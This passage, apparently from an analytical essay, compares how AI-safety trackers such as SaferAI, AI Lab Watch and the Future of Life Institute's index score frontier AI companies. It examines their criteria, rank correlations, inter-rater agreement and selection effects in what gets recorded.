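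The overall ceiling of 54 per cent is three times the median, so companies could apparently improve a great deal by copying each other. The gap between ceiling and median is largest in governance, where Stelling and colleagues suggest good practices exist but few companies adopt them. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. The ceiling is lowest in risk analysis, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to do it well for AI.

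The ceiling is probably somewhat too high, because taking the best of twelve scores on each criterion tends to select scores that were too generous. Also, on 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five leading developers. As the researchers acknowledge, such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. But if a leading developer calls a commitment impractical, it is still useful to point to a competitor that has made it.

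### Why the benchmark is so demanding

SaferAI deliberately chose a standard that no AI company meets. Stelling and colleagues call it "aspirational" and say they wanted to show how far companies are from the practices of mature high-risk industries, because regulators, investors and the public may expect similar assurance from AI. A company can therefore score 34 per cent and still be among the most careful in its industry.

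Risk tolerance, the most risk that a company is willing to accept, shows how demanding the company's standard is. Ideally, a company would state it as a probability and a severity, such as less than a 1 per cent chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. All twelve companies scored zero on the criterion for doing this fully. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept.

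Airlines have decades of accident data to support such numbers, while an AI company that published one today would largely be guessing. But unless a company says how much risk it considers acceptable, outsiders can't tell when it has taken too much. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they also write that a low score means a framework, taken at face value, "likely describes inadequate risk management". Both can be true, because the field may not have adequate methods yet.

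The researchers acknowledge that companies may do more or less than they publish. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. The researchers also say that they assess whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could get credit for a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring auditors who lack expertise.

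The scoring scale doesn't quite fit this last caveat. To earn 75 per cent, a company's implementation must appear "thorough" and its approach must demonstrate expertise, but a rater who sees only a promise has little basis for judging implementation. The top scores are best read as praise for detailed, well-informed writing.

A more detailed framework also exposes a company to more liability under SB 53. Stelling and colleagues reply that this exposure is the accountability frameworks are supposed to provide. However, they scored Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy rather than the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote to satisfy SB 53, because the policy was more comprehensive. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent therefore applies to its voluntary promises, and the compliance framework would probably have scored lower.

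### Looking for unknown risks and other ways of finding out

A few of the 65 criteria are about whether a company has committed to finding out what its models can do. These are the most relevant to willful blindness, and scores on them vary widely.

| What the company commits to | Highest score | Companies at 10% or below |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for unknown risks before release | 10% (Amazon) | 12 of 12 |
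| Looking for unknown risks after release | 50% (Meta, Cohere) | 9 of 12 |
| Testing as hard as a real attacker would | 90% (OpenAI) | 5 of 12 |
| Testing at set intervals | 100% (Anthropic) | 7 of 12 |
| Letting outsiders replicate its tests | 50% (Anthropic) | 9 of 12 |
| Not interfering with outsiders' findings | 0% | 12 of 12 |

Nine companies scored zero on looking for unknown risks before release. Amazon scored 10 per cent, and G42 and NVIDIA scored 7 per cent each. Companies typically track two to four known dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and describe no process for discovering others. A new kind of risk could go unnoticed until it has caused harm.

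This finding is easy to overstate, because companies can also look for unknown risks after release. Meta does relatively well at this. It describes workshops with experts to find new threats and is willing to add "entirely new risk domains" to its assessments. However, this process starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, so it may miss less capable models that are still harmful. Anthropic ranked first overall despite scoring zero on looking for unknown risks both before and after release.

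A company can also score zero while still looking for new kinds of risk. Anthropic published research on open-ended red teaming in 2022, but the researchers gave it no credit because they couldn't tell whether the practice had continued. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised a "dedicated workstream" for identifying new categories of risk and wrote that its existing list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It later removed the promise. That must have been deliberate, whereas a company that never made such a promise may not have thought of it. Even so, OpenAI may have continued the work after removing the promise.

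### Promises that became weaker

Stelling and colleagues found other cases by comparing successive versions of a framework:

- In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. In the August version it said only that it "may" give such teams fuller versions of its publications.
- Google DeepMind had set a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. In the next version it removed the example and the dates. It also allowed itself to justify releasing a model by how little risk the model adds to what competitors' models already pose.
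- Anthropic weakened its standard for protecting dangerous models against theft by insiders. It did so a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, a model to which the standard applied.

These comparisons are much like tracker entries, and readers can check them without accepting any of SaferAI's weights. Anthropic's change is the most suspicious because its timing suggests that the company may not have been ready to meet the original standard. That would be a reason to criticize it for lowering the standard, but not for avoiding knowledge, since it would have had to know that it was falling short. The researchers found no clear justification for these changes, but note that internal practice may have stayed the same or improved.

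### Comparing scores from different rounds

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, on a scale from 0 to 5. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's explanation of the system, sets the threshold for "strong" risk management at above 4. Chow (2024) reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that none of the six companies came close to that score. Anthropic scored highest with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", and Meta and Mistral AI "very weak". xAI got 0 because, Campos said, it had published barely anything about risk management.

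It is tempting to convert Anthropic's 2.2 out of 5 into 44 per cent and conclude that the company had fallen by ten points by December 2025. But in 2024 the researchers had considered everything a company published, including system cards and research papers. They later restricted themselves to frameworks for three reasons:

- A framework is a formal, continuing commitment, while a research paper may describe something a company did once.
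- Large companies publish more, which could give them an unfair advantage.
- System cards vary in detail even between models from the same company.

These are good reasons, but the change made the two sets of scores measure different things. A company that had earned most of its marks for research could lose them without doing anything differently.

Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), which covered an earlier round of the framework scores that July, overlooked this. It described the 2024 ratings as "the same analysis" and wrote that Meta had "leapfrogged" Google DeepMind, which had previously scored twice as high. Meta published a framework between the rounds, so some of its improvement may be real, but comparing the two rounds can't establish how much. Google DeepMind objected that the July report didn't take all of its safety efforts into account. That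 is true, but the omission affects the comparison with 2024 more than the July rating, which was meant to cover only frameworks.

Even scores from the same year can differ. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a table of scores from July 2025, uses nearly the same criteria and numbering as the December study, so it very probably shows an earlier stage of SaferAI's ratings. Meta's score for risk identification is 33 per cent in the table and 23 per cent in the study, while OpenAI's score for justifying which risks it excludes is 10 per cent in the table and 50 per cent in the study. Stelling and colleagues name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having updated their frameworks during the analysis, so the raters seem to have changed their minds about the same text or applied a slightly different checklist to it.

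A ten-point change in one dimension moves the total by 2.5 points, which is more than the gap between many neighboring companies in the ranking. But scores for finding unknown risks hardly changed. OpenAI scored 3 per cent in the July table and zero in the later study, and the other four companies scored zero in both. Raters find it easier to agree that a company says nothing about a subject than to agree on how well a company covers it.

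### Ratings published in 2026

SaferAI does not appear to have published a new round of ratings in 2026. It revised the study that year to mention version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) released on 24 February, but Anthropic's score is still based on version 2.2 from May 2025.

The safety frameworks domain of the July 2026 AI Safety Index is the closest thing to a newer rating. In it, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who makes decisions. SaferAI found much the same in 2025, when no company scored above 25 per cent for numerical thresholds and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits. The Index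 doesn't independently confirm SaferAI's findings, because SaferAI supplied evidence for it.

SaferAI's criteria and weights make it possible to estimate how some later changes would affect a score. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework scored 50 per cent on the criterion about pausing development when safeguards fall short, which is worth 3.25 per cent of the total. In version 3.0, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally. If the new version scored zero on this criterion and nothing else changed, Anthropic's overall score would fall by 1.6 points, from 34 to about 33 per cent.

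## How far the trackers agree with one another

The trackers agree that Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead of Meta and xAI, but they disagree about Google DeepMind. Their agreement would be stronger evidence than any single score if they had reached it independently, but part of it comes from using the same material.

The trackers' scores can't be compared directly. In 2025 OpenAI received 17 per cent from AI Lab Watch, 33 per cent from SaferAI and a C+ from the Future of Life Institute, while an academic study of its promises to the White House gave it 83 per cent. The scores differ mainly because the raters assessed different things and set different standards, so it makes more sense to compare how they rank the companies.

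### Three rankings of five companies

Only five companies appear in all three 2025 rankings. The scores below come from AI Lab Watch (2025), the Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's Index, and Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI.

| Company | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | SaferAI, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27% (1st) | 2.67 (1st) | 34% (1st) |
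| OpenAI | 17% (3rd) | 2.31 (2nd) | 33% (2nd) |
| Google DeepMind | 21% (2nd) | 2.08 (3rd) | 20% (4th) |
| Meta | 5% (4th) | 1.10 (5th) | 21% (3rd) |
| xAI | 3% (5th) | 1.17 (4th) | 16% (5th) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. To calculate it for the Index and SaferAI, take the difference between each company's two ranks and square it:

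- Anthropic and OpenAI have the same rank in both, so they contribute 0.
- Google DeepMind and xAI each differ by one place, so they contribute 1 each.
- Meta differs by two places, so it contributes 4.

The squares add up to 6. For n companies, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 36 ÷ 120 = 0.7.

With only five companies, a correlation this high could be chance. Of the 120 ways to order them, 14 would correlate with the Index's ranking at 0.7 or more, so a random ranking would do at least this well about 12 per cent of the time.

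The result also depends on near-ties. In the Index, xAI leads Meta by 0.07 points. In SaferAI's study, Anthropic and OpenAI are one percentage point apart, as are Meta and Google DeepMind. Depending on which company ranks higher in each of these three pairs, the correlation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. Meta overtook xAI in the July 2026 Index, and using that edition would raise the correlation to 0.9 even though SaferAI's scores had not changed.

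For the same five companies, AI Lab Watch has a correlation of 0.8 with the Index and 0.7 with SaferAI. Comparing AI Lab Watch with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) is a slightly better test, because both came out in July 2025 and both also rated DeepSeek. With six companies the correlation is 0.89, and random rankings would agree at least this closely less than 2 per cent of the time. The agreement is almost certainly not due to luck, but it could be due to the two trackers relying on the same sources.

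They agreed particularly well on risk assessment, where AI Lab Watch gave Anthropic 44 per cent, OpenAI 32 and Google DeepMind 29, and gave Meta, xAI and DeepSeek 1 per cent or less. The Index ranked the same three companies highest, in the same order, and gave Meta a D and both xAI and DeepSeek an F. The risk assessment scores are more relevant to willful blindness than the overall scores, because they concern whether companies looked for dangerous capabilities. They also dated quickly, since by December xAI had disclosed more about its testing and the Future of Life Institute had raised its grade to a D.

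### Why SaferAI ranks Meta above Google DeepMind

The most striking disagreement is about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind about four times as much as Meta. (Stelling and colleagues quote its scores as 20 and 5 per cent, but Google DeepMind had 21 in the July version.)

Investors have a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance records. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies that publish such ratings in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. They divided the disagreement into three parts:

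- Scope accounted for 38 per cent. One agency might include lobbying, for example, while another ignores it.
- Measurement accounted for 56 per cent. Two agencies might both rate how a company treats its workers, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at lawsuits.
- Weighting accounted for only 6 per cent. Agencies can agree on each part of a company's record and still disagree about which parts matter most.

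Those correlations aren't comparable with the 0.7 above because they cover hundreds of companies and use ratings rather than ranks. But the three categories are useful for comparing AI trackers too.

Stelling and colleagues say the trackers disagree about Meta because the other trackers counted more than written commitments. They found that Meta made more explicit commitments about modeling threats and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind relied more on discretionary wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

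AI Lab Watch's category scores largely support this explanation. Google DeepMind led Meta by 16.4 points, of which 7.6 came from risk assessment and 3.9 from safety research. About 70 per cent of the gap therefore came from two categories that concern what companies did rather than what they promised, and SaferAI gave no credit for either category.

Different weightings can't explain the trackers' disagreement over Meta and Google DeepMind. Meta scored lower than Google DeepMind in all seven of AI Lab Watch's categories, so no set of weights would have put Meta ahead. SaferAI's order depends more on its weights. Google DeepMind would move ahead of Meta if risk treatment counted for a little more than a third of the total instead of a quarter. But even if SaferAI had counted only risk treatment, Google DeepMind would have led by just seven points, 27 per cent to 20.

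Differences in scope don't explain all of the disagreement, because the Index and SaferAI also disagreed when both rated safety frameworks at about the same time. The Index has a domain for these frameworks, with four indicators that match SaferAI's four dimensions. In December 2025 its reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C+ in this domain and Meta a D+.

This looks like a difference in measurement. The Future of Life Institute called Meta's framework "relatively comprehensive" and the only one with thresholds based on outcomes, but objected that Meta had set its trigger for safeguards too high. SaferAI gives credit for describing a threshold in detail even if the company has set it too high. So the same passage could raise Meta's score from SaferAI and lower its score in the Index. The reviewers' freedom to choose their own weights may also have contributed.

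For this pair of companies, scope seems to matter most, followed by measurement. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found that measurement mattered more than scope for sustainability ratings, but one pair of companies is not enough to show that AI trackers differ from them in this respect.

They also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall opinion of a company influences its scores on particular topics. The Index could easily have this problem, because the same people grade a company in several domains and know its reputation. In December 2025, Anthropic received the highest grade, or tied for it, in all six domains. It may have deserved those grades, but reviewers' general admiration for the company could have produced the same pattern.

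### The study of the White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. A similar academic study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored all 16 companies on whether they had publicly shown that they were keeping these older commitments.

The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. One question was whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and another was whether it had a program to detect insider threats. A company got one point if its own publications contained enough evidence for a yes, and zero otherwise. The researchers looked at material published up to the end of 2024 and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analyses. Each company therefore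 controlled the evidence about itself, and, as with AI Lab Watch, a zero may only mean that the company didn't disclose what it did. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything.

OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83 per cent. Anthropic got 80 per cent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. Apple came last with 13 per cent.

These scores are much higher than the trackers' scores partly because the questions are easier. Every company got a point for reporting what its models can do, which also helps market them. Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even when a company also acted against the commitment. For example, they gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

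Their scoring also implicitly gives some commitments more weight than others, because each question counts equally but the number of questions varies. For example, public reporting has seven questions, while rewards for outsiders who report flaws have only two. Another four questions concern watermarks and similar labels for generated sound and images. Eight of the companies didn't make models that generate either, but they still got all four points for this commitment. Apple's total score was four out of 30.

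Eight companies appear in both this study and SaferAI's: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and Cohere. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.86, which would be very unlikely by chance. Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in both, but in opposite order, and NVIDIA and Cohere take the last two. The raters again differ most on Meta, which is third in SaferAI's ranking and tied for fifth with Amazon in this study's.

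Some of this agreement may reflect the size of the companies rather than how careful they are. The top six in the White House study were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. Large developers have more staff to write policies and reports, and both studies give credit for these documents.

### Why the average moved between versions

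The average score in the published study is 53.3 per cent, though its abstract gives 54. The average in an earlier version was 52.3 per cent. The study scores 16 companies on 30 questions, which makes 480 scores, so the total rose by five points, from 251 to 256.

The averages for groups of companies show who gained them. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent in both versions, and Apple's score didn't change. The eight that signed that September rose from 42.5 to 44.6 per cent, which is five points out of 240. Two of these probably came from the question on sharing information with other companies, where the share of companies earning the point rose from 44 to 56 per cent. The other three probably came from the commitment to protect model weights, where the average rose from 16.7 to 22.9 per cent. (The abstract still gives the old figure of 17 per cent for that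 commitment.)

The evidence in both versions stopped at the end of 2024, so the companies can't have gained the points by improving between versions. Wang and colleagues must have found documents they had missed, reassessed documents they already had, or corrected errors.

The earlier version also listed Anthropic and Microsoft at 83 per cent, level with OpenAI. Those scores were probably mistakes, because they don't fit the averages that version reported for the two companies' groups, while the published scores do. Microsoft's earlier score was ten points higher than its published one. Small revisions like these are normal in research, but they are a reason not to base an argument on a gap of a few points.

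### Tests of agreement between raters

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 items. They agreed on 363 (75.6 per cent), and the whole team discussed the rest before settling on final scores. Wang and colleagues call this rate "substantial agreement".

With yes-or-no questions, however, raters often agree by chance. If two people each answered at random, saying yes 53 per cent of the time, they would agree on about half the items, since 0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by setting chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1. Assuming that the first round of scores contained about as many yeses as the final one, the two researchers' kappa was roughly (0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502) = 0.51, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

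They disagreed on 117 items, or about seven per company, while OpenAI leads Anthropic by only one item. Discussion may well have settled most of the disputes correctly, and the team was still refining its criteria as it scored, so two people using the finished criteria would probably agree more often. But careful readers still disagreed on almost a quarter of the items, even though these were yes-or-no questions with wording taken from the promises. The researchers blamed vague commitments and differences in how much detail companies publish, which are problems for anyone who rates AI companies.

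None of the four trackers appears to have published a comparable test. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute each had several raters but did not report how closely they agreed, and AI Lab Watch had only one scorer.

SaferAI's ratings would be the easiest to test. Stelling and colleagues describe them as "replicable" and have published the criteria that a second team would need. That team could score a few of the frameworks without looking at the original scores, then report how much the two sets differed. SaferAI's scale has seven levels, so exact matches would probably be rarer than in the White House study, but a rater who gives 25 per cent instead of 10 changes the total less than one who gives 1 instead of 0.

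Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* describes a newer index that rates how much influence AI companies give the people their systems affect. Its design included these checks from the start. For each release, two people are to score a sample of the evidence independently. The index also reports how stable the ranking is when its components change, and gives each score as a range, from the score if missing evidence counts as zero to the score if it earns full marks.

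Such ranges can be very wide. OpenAI scored 0.32 out of 1 on the questions with evidence, which were only about 40 per cent of the total. If the gaps were spread evenly, its true score could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.73. Anthropic scored 0.20 with evidence on 28 per cent of the questions, so its range would be 0.06 to 0.78. OpenAI's lead on the known questions is therefore weak evidence of which company is better. The four trackers' scores would probably look less precise too with ranges like these.

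### Material that the trackers share

Two trackers that agree provide less evidence if one of them got its information from the other. The Future of Life Institute discloses that it uses other trackers' work. The Summer 2025 edition of its index used SaferAI's assessment for the whole safety frameworks domain and AI Lab Watch's list of safety research for one of the four indicators on existential safety. Reviewers still chose the grades, but for safety frameworks they worked from SaferAI's analysis.

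That summer the Index gave both Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks a D+. SaferAI also rates the two frameworks about equally, but the Index's grades partly reflect SaferAI's opinion, so they aren't fully independent support for its scores. The Index's reviewers were still free to disagree with SaferAI, and by December they had graded Google DeepMind a full letter above Meta.

This borrowing probably had little effect on the correlation of 0.7. In December 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C+ for their frameworks, while xAI and Meta received a D+. These grades therefore widened the gap between the top three and the other two, but they can't explain the order within either group.

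Information also passes between the other trackers. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch for their claim that Grok 4 exceeded hacking thresholds in xAI's draft framework, which xAI later removed. If AI Lab Watch had misread the test results, the mistake would now appear in two places and look better supported.

Even trackers compiled without reference to each other would rely on many of the same company documents. If a company exaggerated its testing in a system card, several trackers could agree in giving it too much credit. The people who run the trackers also tend to share a concern about catastrophic risks, which may lead them to similar judgments.

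### Where agreement is informative

Agreement is most convincing where the trackers used different evidence and the gap between companies is large. Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher than Meta in all three rankings and in the White House study, and higher than xAI in every ranking that included it. SaferAI assessed companies' promises, AI Lab Watch assessed mostly their actions, and the Index assessed both. Only a large error common to all of them would reverse this result, so it is reasonable to conclude that in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI had documented considerably more safety work than Meta or xAI.

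There is good reason to rank Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta in 2025 on testing and research, but less reason to do so on the firmness of their written commitments, because SaferAI and the Index disagree about those.

The trackers also agree that even the best companies fall well short of the trackers' standards, but this is weaker evidence than the ranking because it depends on how demanding those standards are. The White House study used more lenient questions, and four companies scored above 70 per cent.

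None of this evidence supports singling out OpenAI for avoiding knowledge of its models' dangers. The Midas Project has made some of its most serious allegations against OpenAI, but the company is in the top three of every ranking here. In July 2025, both trackers that graded risk assessment put it second.

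## What enters the record and what is left out

OpenAI receives high scores but also faces serious allegations, partly because it publishes and promises more than most AI companies. Scorecards tend to reward this, but it also gives critics more material. Both results are selection effects, which are distortions that arise because some facts are more likely than others to enter the record.

### How a failure becomes an entry

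Before a safety failure can appear as an entry in a tracker, several things usually have to happen:

- The failure leaves a trace outside the company, in a published document, a leak or a survey answer.
- The trace conflicts with something the company promised.
- Someone who runs a tracker notices the conflict and thinks it worth writing up.

Companies differ in how many checkable promises they make, how often they break them, and how many of the breaches outsiders notice. Suppose one company makes 20 checkable promises, breaks 10 per cent of them, and publishes so much that outsiders notice 80 per cent of the breaches. It can expect 20 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.6 entries. Another company makes four such promises, breaks 50 per cent of them, and publishes so little that outsiders notice only 25 per cent of the breaches. It can expect 4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5 entries. The more open company would have about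 three times as many entries, although it breaks its promises at a fifth of the rate.

These numbers are invented, but a list of breaches can't rule out such a case because it doesn't show how many promises each company kept. Scoring every company on the same fixed set of questions avoids this particular problem.

Companies that disclose more may draw more criticism. In the 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using a model internally before, rather than after, broad internal use. It gave no other company this advice, probably because only OpenAI had disclosed how its external testing related to its internal use. Other companies may have done the same or worse. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex also relied on OpenAI's own system card, and xAI itself published the figure showing that it had exceeded its limit on dishonesty.

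Leaks are also selective, because they depend on employees who are willing to talk and journalists who are interested in the company. The Institute criticizes Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which someone promises not to criticize the company. If such agreements work, they keep unflattering accounts out of the record. Meta's enforcement became public and counted against it, but a company whose former employees comply would escape this criticism.

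### The page of integrity incidents

On 10 July 2024 Stein-Perlman announced a page on AI Lab Watch that collected "integrity incidents", such as apparent lies and broken promises by AI companies. In the comments on the announcement, *New page*, a reader was pleasantly surprised by how short the Google DeepMind section was, but asked how much this meant, since Stein-Perlman might hear more about companies in the San Francisco Bay Area, where he lived, or might not have looked very hard at Google DeepMind.

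Stein-Perlman answered that readers should "read a bit into it". He confirmed that he was in the Bay Area and said people in his circle were especially aware of what happened at Anthropic. He also thought OpenAI and Anthropic had more incidents partly because they said more in public and made more commitments, which he considered a good thing. He knew of no incidents at xAI, apart from Elon Musk's personal conduct, because the company never talked about safety. He warned readers not to conclude from this that xAI was trustworthy.

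Other evidence fits his account of his own blind spots. Stein-Perlman's newsletter, also called *AI Lab Watch*, published twelve posts between late May 2024 and June 2025. Two of the titles mention Anthropic, one mentions OpenAI, and none mentions any other company. This is only weak evidence of bias, because both companies rewrote their safety frameworks in that period and he was right to cover it. But his readers seem to have had similar interests. One responded to the new page by suggesting an addition to the section on Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements.

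xAI's record over the next two years better supports his explanation. In July 2024, he knew of no safety-related incidents at the company. By the end of August 2025, it had missed one of its own deadlines and exceeded its own limit on dishonesty. This is probably because xAI had started to make promises with dates and numbers that outsiders could check, not because it had suddenly become less honest.

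Stein-Perlman wanted the page to compare the companies but gave up because he had little confidence in his overall judgments, especially those he could justify to others. He gave Google DeepMind credit "to some small but positive degree" for mostly not getting caught, which seems about right. A short section counts more in Google DeepMind's favor than in xAI's, because a company that publishes research and policies has more chances to get caught. It is hard to say how much more without knowing how thoroughly he searched.

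### Whether a "wall of shame" discourages firm promises

Someone once suggested online that a watchdog should maintain something like a "wall of shame" to make it harder for companies to back down on safety. Stein-Perlman replied that this was "somewhat rough" because it would discourage companies from making commitments substantial and specific enough for outsiders to show that a company had broken them. It could also shame the wrong companies, since a company that makes several real commitments and breaks some tends to be better than one that makes none.

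The other person then proposed a table with a column for each company and a row for each thing that companies should do. A cell would be black if the company had never promised to do it, orange if it had promised, and green if it had done so. A company could improve its column by making a promise, even before keeping it. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was progress. But he thought that nearly all existing commitments were too vague and too different to compare, and that it was easy for companies to talk about the future. He would rather look at things other than commitments.

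Some trackers already penalize missing promises. SaferAI gives 0 per cent for any criterion that a framework doesn't mention, and the Seoul Tracker graded companies partly on whether they had published the promised components. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings may lead companies to make strong commitments mainly for the sake of their reputation. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less if they worry about Watchtower and more if they worry about SaferAI. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is stronger.

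SB 53 addresses part of Stein-Perlman's objection, because a large developer can no longer stay out of the record by publishing no framework. But the law gives companies a new reason to be vague, because it enforces promises they write themselves. Anthropic wrote a thinner document for legal compliance, and xAI removed its numerical limit six months after the law took effect. Both moves are what we would expect from Stein-Perlman's argument, though neither company has said it acted for this reason.

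The fine is unlikely to be the main reason. Gallagher argues that a maximum penalty of $1 million does little to deter violations by a company valued at $730 billion, as OpenAI was when she wrote. If she is right, the penalty is probably also too small to discourage such a company from making promises. The publicity around an official finding might matter more.

Stein-Perlman worried less that companies would clearly violate their policies than that the policies were so weak and vague that companies could comply and still be unsafe. He therefore considered tracking compliance overrated. If he is right, some of the most dangerous conduct would never lead to a Watchtower entry, because it would not break any promise.

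A tracker could reduce the problem by publishing the number of checkable promises a company has made next to the number it has broken. Someone would have to decide what counts as one promise, which would invite disputes, but readers could at least distinguish a company that broke two of its twenty promises from one that broke two of two.

### How trackers score silence

A rater who finds nothing about a safety practice can give a zero, mark the answer as unknown, or leave out the question or the company. The choice varies by tracker.

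| Tracker | What happens when it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| Midas Project's Watchtower | Usually no entry, unless the company had promised to publish something |
| AI Lab Watch | Usually a low score or zero |
| AI Safety Index | Staff note that they found nothing, and reviewers decide what this means; staff leave out some subjects that companies rarely disclose |
| SaferAI | 0 per cent for a missing criterion; no score for a company without a framework |

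A grading sheet for an earlier edition of the Index, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), shows the second approach. The staff wrote "No information found" for both Meta's system for reporting serious incidents and its commitments to notify governments when a model crosses a red line. This accurately describes what they knew, but reviewers still have to turn it into part of a letter grade, and nobody outside the panel can tell whether they treated it as a gap in the evidence or as a failure.

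SaferAI ranks only companies that have published a framework. Cohere published one, scored 8 per cent and came last, while Mistral promised one but never published it and so isn't ranked. Stelling and colleagues name Mistral in a footnote with five other signatories of the Seoul commitments that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung also signed the commitments, but they appear neither among the twelve ranked companies nor in the footnote. Anyone who copies only the ranking will make Cohere look like the worst company in the industry, although several others did less.

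#### Google's security

Google's security is a good test of these methods because both Hendrycks and Stein-Perlman thought it was better than AI Lab Watch's 2024 scores suggested.

The study of the White House commitments shows a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues used three questions to judge how companies protect their model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got the highest score, two out of three, and eleven companies got zero. Anthropic earned credit as the only company to indicate that it had an insider risk program, while OpenAI and Microsoft earned theirs by describing secure research environments and access controls. Google scored somewhere in between, but it may well have all of these measures and disclose less about them.

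Wang and colleagues recognize that a company could weaken its security by describing it in full. But at least one company had met each of their three criteria, so they argue that the others could disclose more without much risk. Their argument is a fair criticism of Google's openness, but it is not evidence that Google's weights are easier to steal.

The Future of Life Institute avoids this mistake by not grading investment in protecting weights, but this means a company's score is the same whether its security is excellent or terrible. A better approach than either would be to mark security as "unknown", leave it out of the total, and show readers how much of the total is missing.

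#### Chinese companies

Of the three Chinese companies in the Index, only Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments. None of the three has published a framework, but only Z.ai broke a promise by not doing so. A wall of shame would therefore list Z.ai but not Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. Yet Z.ai was the only one of the three to answer the Institute's survey in 2026, and the Institute calls it more transparent than its Chinese peers.

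The Institute tries to correct for another distortion by explaining in its grading sheets the Chinese rules that apply in each domain. American and European companies often show their safety work through voluntary policies, which are easy for Western reviewers to find. Chinese companies may have less reason to write such policies because they work under a mixture of national laws, local rules, technical standards and official guidance.

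This is fairer than treating the lack of a voluntary policy as the lack of any safeguard, but reviewers may give a company credit for rules without seeing whether it follows them. The Institute writes that the ratings of all three companies largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than their own leadership on safety. DeepSeek still received an F, so the credit can't have been large.

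### Evidence that goes out of date

Some entries never go out of date, such as the fact that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate above its own limit. Others do. "xAI has not published a full safety framework" was true in July 2025 and false a month later. Every score can go out of date too, because it describes a company's practices at a particular time, and so can many complaints about missing documents.

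Trackers run by one or a few people are especially likely to fall behind. According to the Future of Life Institute, AI Lab Watch was last updated on 15 September 2025 and its companion site on safety claims on 1 September. Even while the project was active, Stein-Perlman's newsletter published nothing between 4 November 2024 and 18 April 2025. The Seoul deadline fell in this gap. The Midas Project covered it, but if there had been fewer trackers, perhaps nobody would have.

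The Institute still uses the list of safety research from AI Lab Watch, an abandoned tracker. The Institute's staff added research published since the list's last update and research from companies that Stein-Perlman hadn't covered.

Larger projects have cut-off dates, which can affect companies unequally. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. Most of the companies had signed the White House commitments at least 15 months earlier, but Apple had signed only in July 2024. The comparison wasn't quite fair to Apple, though it was so far behind that more time might not have lifted it out of last place.

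The Institute chose the companies for its 2026 Index in April. At that point DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable, but the Institute kept it for one more edition because the company was continuing to invest in research. DeepSeek then released its V4 model. If the Institute had applied its capability rule strictly, it would have dropped the company just before a major release.

SaferAI discloses only in a footnote to its study that Anthropic has since replaced the framework that was scored, and a reader of the ranking could easily miss it. According to the Institute, SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, so the ratings website may be more current than the study. A critic should check both and cite the version of the framework along with the score.

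### Corrections and credit for good conduct

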